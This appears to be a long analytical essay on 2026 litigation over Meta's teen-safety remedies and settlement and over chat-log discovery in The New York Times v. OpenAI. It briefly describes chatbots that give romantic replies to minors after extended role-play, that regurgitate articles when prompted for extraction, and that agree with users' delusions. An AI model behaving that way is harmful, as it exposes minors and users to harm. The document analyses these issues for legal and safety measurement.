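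This line is hard to defend logically, because an order to pause the feed after every fifty posts would apply regardless of what the posts were about. But Gonzalez Rogers had excluded the endless feed from the states' unfair design claim in the federal case, and a trial judge expecting an appeal had good reason to be careful. Biedscheid also wrote that he was granting no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms, but Meta can't stop recommending children's accounts to adult strangers, as he ordered, without changing what those algorithms do.

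His other reason was that he had power over only one competitor. If Instagram lost infinite scroll and TikTok kept it, teenagers might move to TikTok, and Meta would suffer for being the company that New Mexico sued. This concern didn't rule out every restriction, since the 90-hour cap also applies only to Meta. He seems to have treated it as a matter of degree, because the cap affects the heaviest users while a change to the feed would affect every minor.

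The refusal on age checks probably matters most. Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but adopted measures from Meta that he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must ask users it predicts are under 13 to prove their age, mark their accounts for deletion if they don't do so within 30 days, and try to build a better prediction model within two years. The obstacle was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts collecting personal data from children under 13 without parental notice and consent, because checking a child's age normally requires collecting such data. The Federal Trade Commission had announced in early 2026 that it wouldn't enforce the law against certain age checks, but Biedscheid pointed out that the agency could change its position. The agency's reversal on Rytr suggests that his concern was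 justified.

The state's lawyers had asked for age checks with 99 percent accuracy to keep out children under 13, according to MLex's *New Mexico lays out remedy trial case for Meta age-verification, monitor*. If one in a hundred people signing up were under 13, a system that let everybody in would be 99 percent accurate. A usable rule would therefore need two numbers: the share of children under 13 that the checks must catch and the share of older users they may wrongly block.

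Every other protection for minors depends on these checks, but Biedscheid's rules are inconsistent about whether Meta is responsible when the checks fail. The notification rule covers accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to minors. If a fifteen-year-old fools the system into treating her as an adult, Meta can send her notifications all night without breaking that rule. The time limit and the chatbot rule cover users under 18, so under a literal reading, Meta violates them whenever it mistakes her for an adult.

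Attorney General Raúl Torrez has taken the question to the legislature, and by mid-August he was working with lawmakers on two bills, according to Gioino (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing for legislators, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms the state won, but according to a note on the same slide, the court stopped short of mandating strict checks.

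The monitor would have had authority for at least five years to investigate Meta's internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish its findings, according to Fortune (2026). Returning to his factory comparison, Biedscheid wrote that an ordinary monitor measures known pollutants against set limits, but this one would have chosen both the pollutants and the limits. That was a fair objection to the state's draft but a weaker reason for having no monitor at all, since he could have appointed one just to check the numbers in his own order. Instead, Meta will report on its own compliance every June 30 and December 31. The state can go back to court if it finds a violation, but the decree doesn't give it a right to inspect Meta's systems to look for one. Biedscheid left open the option of appointing a monitor later for any rule that causes constant disputes.

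### Five percent better at finding new abuse material

Platforms can detect known abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints. New material isn't in the database, so a classifier has to recognize it or a person has to report it. Quartz reports that the state wanted Meta to detect 99 percent of new material, and that Meta listed this target among the demands it couldn't meet. Biedscheid instead ordered Meta to measure its current detection rate within 30 days and improve it by "no less than 5%" by the end of the five years. He doesn't explain how he chose 5 percent.

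Suppose Meta now detects 60 percent of new material. A 5 percent improvement could mean 5 percent of 60, which sets the target at 63 percent, or five percentage points, which sets it at 65. The order would therefore cut the missed share from 40 percent to 37 or 35, while the state's target would have cut it to 1 percent. Under the first reading, the worse Meta's current detection rate is, the less it has to improve. If it detects 20 percent, it only needs to reach 21. If Meta already detects 96 percent, it can't comply under either reading, because the target would be above 100 percent.

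The order also does not define the rate. The natural meaning is the material Meta finds divided by all the new material on its platforms, but nobody knows that total because it includes what Meta missed. The state's 99 percent target had the same problem.

Meta could estimate the total by having people review a random sample of uploads, but abuse material is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. If one upload in a million were new abuse material, reviewers would have to look at a million uploads, on average, to find one example. Meta would need about 4,100 examples in each of the two measurements to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 63 percent from one of 60 percent, using the conventional test of statistical significance. It would need about 1,500 in each to distinguish 65 percent from 60 percent.

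A method that takes less work is to compare the classifier's flags with user reports. Say users report 100 new images in a month, reviewers confirm them, and Meta's classifier had independently flagged 60. The classifier's detection rate is then about 60 percent, provided that the reported images are typical of the rest. They probably aren't, because two offenders trading images in private don't report each other, and the classifier may do worse on what they send than on what ordinary users come across. If so, Meta would overestimate its detection rate. Biedscheid also declined to end encryption on Facebook, which hides the contents of messages from Meta, and he doesn't specify whether material in encrypted messages counts toward the total.

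Meta can therefore choose the method, and it has an incentive to pick one that produces a low baseline. It could also change the method in year four and report an improvement without detecting more images. Biedscheid could have prevented most of these problems by writing "five percentage points" and requiring Meta to use the same NCMEC-approved method for the first and last measurements, with approval given before the first. He already requires Meta to discuss changes to its reporting system with NCMEC, so he could have extended that arrangement to cover the method.

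### A chatbot that must never flirt

The chatbot rule requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its AI chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" such an interaction with a minor.

Biedscheid devoted three paragraphs to the chatbots. He observed that Meta had spent much of both trials describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that Meta should have expected misuse. These paragraphs don't discuss Section 230 or the First Amendment, which dominate his treatment of the feed. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly, but Meta could still argue on appeal that the chatbots' replies are protected speech.

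Checking compliance is harder than for a notification curfew. A language model's output is normally partly random, so it may refuse a flirtatious message a thousand times and play along the next time. Testing can't prove that it never will. If a tester ran 3,000 conversations and found no violation, she could be 95 percent confident that the rate for conversations like those was below about one in 1,000. If New Mexico's teenagers had 50,000 such conversations a month, a rate just under that could still produce nearly fifty violations a month.

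The result also depends on what the tester types. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply after an hour of role-play that began innocently, and a persistent sixteen-year-old will find approaches the tester didn't think of. Fortune reports that in April the state asked the court to have its undercover accounts on Meta's platforms reinstated. Investigators could use such accounts to run tests, but Biedscheid doesn't mention them in his decision.

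Someone then has to decide which replies count. A chatbot that helps a fourteen-year-old write a love poem to a classmate is discussing romance without taking part in one. Reasonable graders might disagree about a chatbot that answers "I love you" with "I care about you too". The half of the rule about adults is worse, because "discusses" could cover a mother asking how to talk to her daughter about a boyfriend, or an adult describing abuse she suffered as a child. Biedscheid surely didn't mean to forbid those conversations, but a cautious company might block them anyway.

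If "prevent" is read literally, every failure is a violation. A judge would probably excuse rare failures if Meta had taken all reasonable steps to avoid them, but then the two sides' experts would argue over what was reasonable, as Judge Tjoflat predicted in LabMD's case. A testable rule would specify a set of opening messages and longer role-plays, the number of times to run each one, a guide for grading the replies and a maximum failure rate. A court that adopted such a rule would be accepting in writing that some minors will get a romantic reply, which may be why nobody proposed one.

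### The appeal

Meta said it would appeal. The nonprofit news site Searchlight New Mexico reported that Meta hadn't filed by August 26 but had asked Biedscheid the week before to let it post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money during an appeal. Torrez expected the process to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask for payment in the meantime, Source NM reported.

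The decision pauses the five-year period during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The wording could mean that Meta needn't follow the rules until the appeal is over, or only that the time spent on appeal doesn't count toward the five years. Under the first reading, a child who is fifteen now could turn eighteen before the protections take effect.

Meta had to report its baseline detection rate by September 5, but only to NCMEC and the state. Its first public compliance report is due on December 31, 2026, unless the appeal changes the schedule.

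## The 2026 Meta settlement as a technical standard

Twenty days after Biedscheid declined to order strict age checks or an outside monitor in New Mexico, Meta accepted accuracy thresholds for its age checks and an independent auditor in a settlement with nearly every other state. The settlement, filed on August 26, 2026, also limits how long and how late teenagers can scroll on Facebook and Instagram. The states will receive more money if Meta's competitors accept similar rules. Terms that Meta and a group of state lawyers negotiated in private could therefore govern most of the social media that American teenagers use.

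### Who settled, and for how much

Published counts of the parties differ, mainly because Texas made a separate deal. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists 51 parties: 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Texas brings the total to 52, the number in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). Of the two remaining states, New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejected the deal and called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm. Only 29 of the settling states were plaintiffs in the federal case in Oakland. The others joined for the settlement, some to end suits in their own courts.

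The 51 will share between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead, a local news site in Texas. Texas gets more than $1 billion. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is certain and $5.3 billion depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. Meta's figures seem to include Texas. If so, part of Texas' share is uncertain too.

Meta will pay in annual installments over ten years, so the guaranteed part costs it about $1.3 billion a year, less than one percent of its revenue. It told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion, which is roughly what ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth today at 5 percent interest. US accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss once it is probable, so Meta apparently doesn't expect to pay the other $5.3 billion.

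The trial had begun on August 18 with the claims of four states, and the lawyers expected it to last through October. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), Meta and the states told Judge Gonzalez Rogers that they had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides. She had to decide only whether the deal was fair, reasonable and equitable and didn't violate the law or public policy. The motion covers this in about two pages, and she approved the deal the same day, though she may well have seen drafts earlier. Biedscheid wrote his rules after a trial, but nobody had to prove to Gonzalez Rogers that two hours of scrolling is a better limit than three, or that the thresholds for age checks were high enough.

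Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement contains no finding against it. The settlement agreement is part of the court's judgment, though, so a state can ask Gonzalez Rogers to hold Meta in contempt for breaking it. The deal doesn't end the suits by families and school districts, and it leaves the states free to pursue the investigations of Meta listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the letter isn't attached to the judgment, so the public can't tell what those investigations are about.

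### Limits on scrolling

By default, teenagers in the participating states get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. Time on a second account counts if Meta detects that the same person owns it. Another default blocks teenagers from posting or looking at their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta also mutes their notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., hides like counts, and interrupts them with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Most of these terms last ten years. Texas got the same time limit and night block, according to Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026).

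The daily limit is stricter than New Mexico's cap of 90 hours a month, unless a teenager's parents switch the limit off. Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the deal historic, though he considers it weaker than his state's result.

Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit, the night block and the muting. Meta says this lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family. The exception is reasonable for a teenager who needs a ride home, but it will weaken the night block for teenagers who stay up messaging each other.

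Most of these rules are good safety specifications. For example, Meta's logs will show whether an account in the teenage group kept loading posts after 120 minutes. Other commitments, at least as Meta summarizes them, are much vaguer. For instance, Meta will "work to improve" how fast it responds to teenagers' reports, a commitment it could meet by answering a few minutes sooner.

For the feed itself, the settlement only requires Meta to offer options. Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta's algorithm doesn't personalize or turn off autoplay, and parents can require either. Teenagers rarely use options like these, as Meta found with Take a Break. Meta will remind them about the unpersonalized feed, which may help a little, but the states would have changed far more by making that feed the default and letting teenagers switch back.

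The settlement lets Meta keep infinite scroll, as Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. In the same article, Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects that the deal relies too much on parents to police a product that Meta should have made safe. Parents who are busy or don't speak English well are probably less likely to use the parental controls. Meta also can't easily tell who is a parent, so a fifteen-year-old with an older friend or a spare account may be able to give herself permission.

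### Sorting users by age

None of these protections applies to a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult. Within a year, Meta must be able to sort its users into children under 13, teenagers and adults, and it must meet accuracy thresholds. The industry calls this age assurance. It covers checking an identity document, estimating age from a video selfie, and guessing it from behavior, such as whom a user follows and what friends write on the user's birthday.

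A high threshold can still leave many people in the wrong group. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 9 million adults, 900,000 teenagers and 100,000 children under 13, and its system must classify 95 percent of each group correctly. A system that just meets this rule misplaces 45,000 teenagers and 450,000 adults. If it puts all of those adults in the teenage group, they make up about a third of that group and have to prove their age or stop scrolling after two hours.

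The platform could move the cutoff to mistakenly flag fewer adults, but it would then miss more teenagers. A single figure for all users, such as the 99 percent target New Mexico requested, would not show this tradeoff.

Even a threshold just for teenagers can be misleading. Suppose that one in five teenagers on this platform gave an adult's birthday when signing up. The system recognizes 99 percent of the honest ones, mostly by accepting the birthdays they gave, and 79 percent of the ones who lied. It passes because it has found 95 percent of all teenagers. But 37,800 of the 45,000 teenagers it missed had lied about their age, and the system exists to find teenagers who lie. A better rule would set a threshold for teenagers who claim to be adults.

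Mistakes also cluster around the cutoff, because people change little when they turn 18. A system could reach the same 95 percent by recognizing nearly every 13-year-old but only 84 percent of 17-year-olds. That would be meaningfully better than the reverse, but the average doesn't show which age group the system misses more often.

Measuring any of this requires users whose real ages are known. Meta can't rely on the birthdays in its records, because the test is meant to find which ones are false. Testing only users who have already shown identification would make the system look better than it is, because people who lied about their age are unlikely to have shown any. An outside survey firm could instead recruit a random sample of families, ask the parents for their children's ages and accounts, and compare the answers with Meta's classifications. With 1,000 teenagers in the sample, a system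 that really recognizes 94 percent of them would still pass a 95 percent threshold about one time in ten. That sampling error is much smaller than the error from testing an unrepresentative group, which a larger sample wouldn't fix.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long opposed mandatory age checks. It argues that they make adults hand over identity documents or face scans that can leak, discourage anonymous speech, and shut out people who have no documents. These concerns apply even when a company first guesses ages from behavior and asks for proof only when someone disputes the guess, because the 450,000 misclassified adults in the example would have to prove their age to correct the error. EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), calls for more action on the data practices behind the harm. It is difficult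 to collect less data about teenagers while identifying them more accurately.

### The auditor

Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will jointly choose an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can question Meta's staff and examine the systems, raw data, internal documents and messages it needs to judge whether Meta has carried out the terms. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

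This is much more than New Mexico got. Access to raw data is especially valuable, given what PwC missed at Facebook. An auditor that can run its own queries doesn't have to accept Meta's description of a control. It could pull a random sample of teenagers' accounts and see how many were still loading posts at 2 a.m.

The public will probably see little of this. Jeff Allen, a cofounder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, reads the agreement as requiring the states to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to use them to decide whether Instagram is safe enough for their child. The trial had been making internal figures public for a week when the settlement ended it. The states gave up that disclosure in return for a view of Meta's systems that could last for years, but they can't share what they see.

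The auditor's job seems to be only to check whether Meta complies with the settlement. If Meta blocked every teenager's feed at midnight and they all moved to YouTube, the auditor could correctly report that Meta had complied, even though the teenagers were sleeping no more than before. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, expects the auditor to go further and ensure that the protections are "actually effective".

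Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, instead wants "effectiveness obligations", with someone other than Meta measuring the harm that young people experience. The states could have based such an obligation on Meta's own 2021 survey. An order could require Meta to halve, within three years, the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who receive unwanted sexual advances in a given week, as measured by an outside firm using the same survey question.

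Meta could fairly object to a target for reducing the harmful experiences teenagers report, because their answers also depend on things it doesn't control, such as what their schools teach them to report. A judge would also have to decide what to do if Meta made every change the experts suggested and the figure fell by only a third. But the states could have avoided both problems by requiring independent measurement without a target. Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences, which leaves the measuring to Meta.

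### Paying the states to bind competitors

Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. Meta argued that teenagers who run into a limit on one app move to another. Biedscheid had worried about the same thing when he refused to ban infinite scroll. Meta stands to lose users and advertising if its competitors don't adopt the protections, so it would probably make this argument whether or not the argument was true.

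The settlement gives the states a financial reason to accept similar terms from YouTube and TikTok. As Meta describes it, the last $5.3 billion of its payment depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age assurance, and each paying $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's last $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If Google settled for YouTube on these terms, the states would collect $5.3 billion from Google and another $2.65 billion from Meta.

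Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty that a corporation pays state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. The danger is that an attorney general will push Google toward Meta's terms because they pay better, even if different rules would suit YouTube better, since teenagers also watch chemistry lessons there. However, the states already had reasons to pursue these companies, and without some such arrangement, settling first puts a company at a disadvantage.

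Competitors can take on equivalent duties through a settlement or similar commitment, become subject to a state or federal law that imposes them, or comply voluntarily and have their compliance verified. Bansal and Hendrix list Snap among the companies that have to be bound, though Meta's summary of the payments mentions only YouTube and TikTok. Once the condition is met, Meta must lengthen its night block and lower its daily limit. A new law could bring about the product changes, but it is hard to see how it would make Google pay $5.3 billion.

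Two equal-treatment clauses tend to keep the terms as they are. If a state settles comparable claims with a competitor on easier terms, it has to give Meta the same terms. A state that let TikTok keep a three-hour limit might therefore have to loosen Meta's. If Meta accepts stricter terms from any one state, all of the states get them within 30 days. This gives Meta a strong reason to refuse every such request, because it can't try a stricter rule in Oregon without adopting it nearly everywhere. This is a serious drawback in a standard that is supposed to last ten years, because the states will learn a lot about what works in that time and may find it hard to apply what they learn.

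The industry-wide condition can also lapse. A new app counts as a competitor if it works like the existing ones, has at least 5 million teenage users, and they spend at least 30 minutes a day on it over four consecutive months. An app that serves AI-generated videos could qualify. If a new competitor's owner hasn't accepted equivalent duties, Meta may no longer have to apply the stricter limits.

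TikTok settled with Alabama a month after Meta's deal. Keller finds that some of the wording is identical to Meta's, but the terms differ. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with TikTok, so TikTok is paying Alabama to help recruit other states. The settlement covers only one state, which is far from industry-wide adoption. In late November, researchers were still saying that Meta's deal would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat signed on (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

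### Agreement instead of legislation

The best argument for the settlement is that legislatures had not managed anything like it. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the US Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but never passed the House. Virginia did pass a law in 2025 that set a one-hour default limit for users under 16, but NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, sued to block it under the First Amendment. Meta can hardly raise the same objection to limits it has agreed to. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for 15 years before becoming a critic, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal could become close to a national baseline if Meta's competitors join.

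Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, answers the critics by observing that neither side gets everything it wants in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. This is a good reply to people who wanted a ban on infinite scroll, but a weaker one to the adults who will have to prove their age, because they weren't a side in the negotiations. The attorneys general represent the public generally, but they were suing on behalf of children. A legislature considering the same age checks would at least have had to vote, and a regulator would normally have had to publish a draft and take comments on the thresholds.

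## The New York Times v. OpenAI: twenty million chat logs in discovery

Meta's auditor will be able to query the company's raw data. At a chatbot company, the most informative raw data are the chat logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. The leading rulings on whether a plaintiff can demand them in bulk come from a copyright case. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for using Times articles to build their products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen such suits from news organizations and authors went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025.

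The publishers wanted the logs partly to find conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, which both sides call regurgitation. The logs were also relevant to OpenAI's main defense, that training on articles is fair use. This exception to copyright depends partly on whether the use harms the market for the original, and the conversations may show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news. Although this is a copyright case, a judge in a safety case deciding whether to release a million conversations about medication would face the same questions of relevance, burden and privacy. Families in injury suits usually start with one user's logs and would need a bulk sample to show how often the same thing happened to other people.

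### Conversations that users had deleted

When ChatGPT users delete a conversation or use a temporary chat, OpenAI normally erases it within about 30 days. The Times asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's output, and a year later the publishers complained to the court that OpenAI had not done so. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." from then on (Wang (2025), in *Order*).

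That meant keeping the deleted conversations of a great many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of May 16, OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the few it destroyed couldn't matter much. This assumes that deleted conversations resemble the rest, which they may not, since someone who has used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall has a reason to delete the evidence.

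OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chat logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. Whether it ever fully complied with the order is disputed. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said compliance was still an "ongoing issue", given how explicit her order had been.

### The fight over the sample

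OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations (OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*). The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 through November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted that as a first step. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with users' identities removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, lost, and took the dispute to Stein, who upheld her orders on January 5, 2026.

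OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had no connection to the claims about ChatGPT's output, and that the publishers conceded this. Wang replied that they had never conceded it, and held that a conversation containing none of the publishers' text could still be relevant to fair use. The other conversations are also useful for checking the search, because a search finds only what its keywords match, and an opponent who sees only the matches can't tell what the search missed.

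OpenAI had already de-identified the whole sample, which weakened its argument about burden. Wang reasoned that either OpenAI had meant to produce the 20 million logs and changed its mind, or it had never meant to and had done the work as a tactic or for some reason it hadn't given. "Neither bode well for OpenAI", she wrote. Stein added that the company had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

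Privacy was OpenAI's strongest argument. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The publishers called the privacy concern a pretext. Wang relied on three safeguards listed in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identities, and the existing protective order. Stein agreed that these were adequate. He also rejected a comparison with wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

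Gmail users also give their messages to Google voluntarily, so voluntariness doesn't distinguish chatbot users from those in OpenAI's example. The Stored Communications Act offers a better distinction. This federal statute generally stops email providers from disclosing the contents of messages in civil suits, but it isn't clear that it protects conversations with a chatbot. If those conversations should be as private as email, Congress may have to pass a law protecting them.

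Stein's ruling is also a little weaker than it looks. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he asked only whether Wang's decisions were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law". Another judge could weigh the same interests and order a smaller sample, or a search, without contradicting him. OpenAI complains that Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different lawsuit, which suggests that one company's concession can raise what courts expect of others.

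### Removing names from free text

De-identification usually starts with the account name, email address and similar fields, which are easy to delete because they are in known places. Personal details in the conversation itself are harder to find. Software looks for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number, and a language model marks words that appear to be names, addresses or passwords. The software then deletes these details or replaces them with labels such as "[NAME]".

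The software can miss identifying details and can also delete ordinary words. If 20 million conversations contained five identifying details each and the software caught 99 percent of them, a million would remain. If engineers make it more aggressive, it starts to remove ordinary words. OpenAI's first production, on December 15, 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, according to the publishers' sanctions motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had added layers to an AI redaction tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version on January 22, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The publishers say this version still hides many of their own names and web addresses, which they need to search for. A safety researcher would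 have the same trouble if ages were redacted, because a conversation about self-harm means something different if the user is fourteen.

Even perfect software of this kind wouldn't make everyone anonymous. A user might tell ChatGPT that she is the only midwife in her county and that her husband has just lost the election for sheriff. The software can remove her name and the county's, but anyone who lives there would recognize her, and a newspaper could identify her from its election coverage. ChatGPT logs often exceed 5,000 words, according to The Decoder, so a single log can contain many such clues.

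OpenAI's updated *Memorandum of Law* (2025) cites a 2010 law review article by Paul Ohm on the failures of anonymization. The best-known failure dates from 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

AOL released its data to the whole world, though, and anyone could use the ID numbers to collect all of one person's searches. The 20 million chats are a random sample from tens of billions, so they will include few from most users, and the readers are lawyers and experts whom a judge can punish for misusing them. The protective order probably protects users more than the de-identification does. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users, and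 neither safeguard addresses that objection.

### What 20 million conversations could measure

The same kind of sample could measure how often a chatbot fails in other ways. Suppose ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to a medical question in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 20 million conversations should contain about 2,000 such conversations. That number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 45, the square root of 2,000. In 95 percent of samples it would fall within about 88 of 2,000, so the sample would estimate the rate to within about 4 percent of its true value.

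The 120 million conversations that the publishers first wanted would have narrowed the margin of error to about 2 percent, a gain that seems too small to justify the dispute. The larger sample would help more with detecting rare failures and tracking changes over time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would turn up about twice in 20 million conversations and twelve times in 120 million. If researchers divided the 20 million by month over 24 months, they would have only about 83 dangerous answers a month, enough to estimate each month's rate to within about 22 percent.

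OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 conversations among the 20 million in which ChatGPT had repeated a publisher's text verbatim, or 0.00012 percent. By its account, the publishers' experts got rates from 0.000002 to 0.00011 percent. The lowest of these is less than one conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have counted differently or used more logs. With only 24 cases, the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or half again as high because of sampling error. The rate is tiny either way, but at the rate OpenAI's expert found, 10 billion conversations would still include about 12,000 with verbatim copying.

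Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles, and got back 2.3 percent of their content on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on non-public models, and by OpenAI's account extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works. A safety case would need both tests like these and the chat logs, because the logs show how often a failure happens to ordinary users, and even a very rare failure may be easy for a determined person to cause.

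Sampling error is the smallest problem with an estimate from these logs. The sample was supposed to be random, but according to the publishers, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Together, the replacements make up nearly 9 percent of the sample. Although the total is still 20 million, the publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, which is when it would be most likely to draw on their current articles.

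The sample could not include conversations that users had already deleted. Suppose these make up 5 percent of all conversations, and dangerous medical answers are ten times as common in them, perhaps because people delete chats about embarrassing symptoms. The true rate of such answers would be 45 percent higher than the rate in the sample. Keeping a few thousand deleted conversations and checking them separately would correct much of this error.

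The sample is also old. It covers two years ending in November 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the models that wrote most of the replies. Because it mixes replies from several models, an average over the whole period may not describe any of them.

Finally, somebody has to decide which answers were dangerous. Nobody can read 20 million conversations, so a program would have to flag the ones that might be dangerous. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 20,000 false alarms alongside the 2,000 real cases. Doctors could check all 22,000 by hand in about 730 hours, at perhaps two minutes each. It would be much harder to find out how many dangerous answers the program missed, as with Meta's detection of abuse material.

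### Why safety researchers can't use the logs

The protective order allows the logs to be used only in this lawsuit. OpenAI says it has also added controls to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. An expert searching the logs for copied news articles may well find ChatGPT agreeing with a user's delusions, but she can't use the logs for her own study of how often this happens.

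Wang could in theory change the order to admit researchers. But she and Stein allowed the production partly because the order restricts what recipients can do with the logs, so loosening it would undermine their reason for overriding users' privacy. A plaintiff with a safety claim would have a better chance of getting such a measurement, because it would be relevant to the case.

OpenAI could also do the counting itself without giving the logs to anyone. Its court filings cite *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study it published in September 2025, in which software sorted conversations by topic so that no researcher had to read them. The drawback is that OpenAI chooses which questions to ask.

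### The deleted book collections

The authors in the case wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, two training datasets that included books from the pirate site Library Genesis. OpenAI deleted them in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its reasons matter for damages, because US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant infringes willfully, and employees who erase pirated books on a lawyer's advice may have known they shouldn't have had them.

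OpenAI first said it had deleted the collections because it no longer used them. When the authors asked for more, it said all its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ruled that a company can't state a reason and then call it privileged to avoid questions about it. She found that OpenAI had waived its privilege over the communications about the deletion. She gave it until December 8 to produce them and until December 19 to make its in-house lawyers available for depositions. She had also read messages from an internal channel about removing the Library Genesis data, and found that most had never been privileged because nobody was asking for or giving legal advice. OpenAI said it would appeal.

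This way around privilege differs from the crime-fraud exception that a judge applied to Meta, because Wang needed only two inconsistent explanations, not evidence of a crime or fraud. An AI company that deletes the results of a safety test could lose privilege the same way if it gives a harmless reason and then refuses to discuss it. Its lawyers will probably learn from the ruling to give no reason.

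The publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI produce the regurgitation tests it had run after they sued, or at least list them as privileged, but she refused for the time being. In its list of privileged documents, OpenAI describes one related item as prepared at the direction of its outside lawyers.

### What OpenAI said it couldn't do

The dispute since then has been about what OpenAI told the court was technically possible. In September 2024 its lawyers said the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently, so the publishers' experts spent months searching the data themselves on OpenAI's laptops in a room in San Francisco. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, declared under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of chat logs for specific content and would have to design one. In August he added that 20 million records was far more than he had ever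 de-identified with the company's tool.

Monaco later testified as the company's official witness. Wang found that he was poorly prepared and that his lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and ordered him to return. At the second deposition, on April 8, 2026, he described Project Giraffe, an effort to stop ChatGPT from regurgitating copyrighted text. According to the publishers, he testified that by June 2023 the project's staff had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations, and that OpenAI had tools to search them. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the publishers' motion, so outsiders can't check this account against his words.

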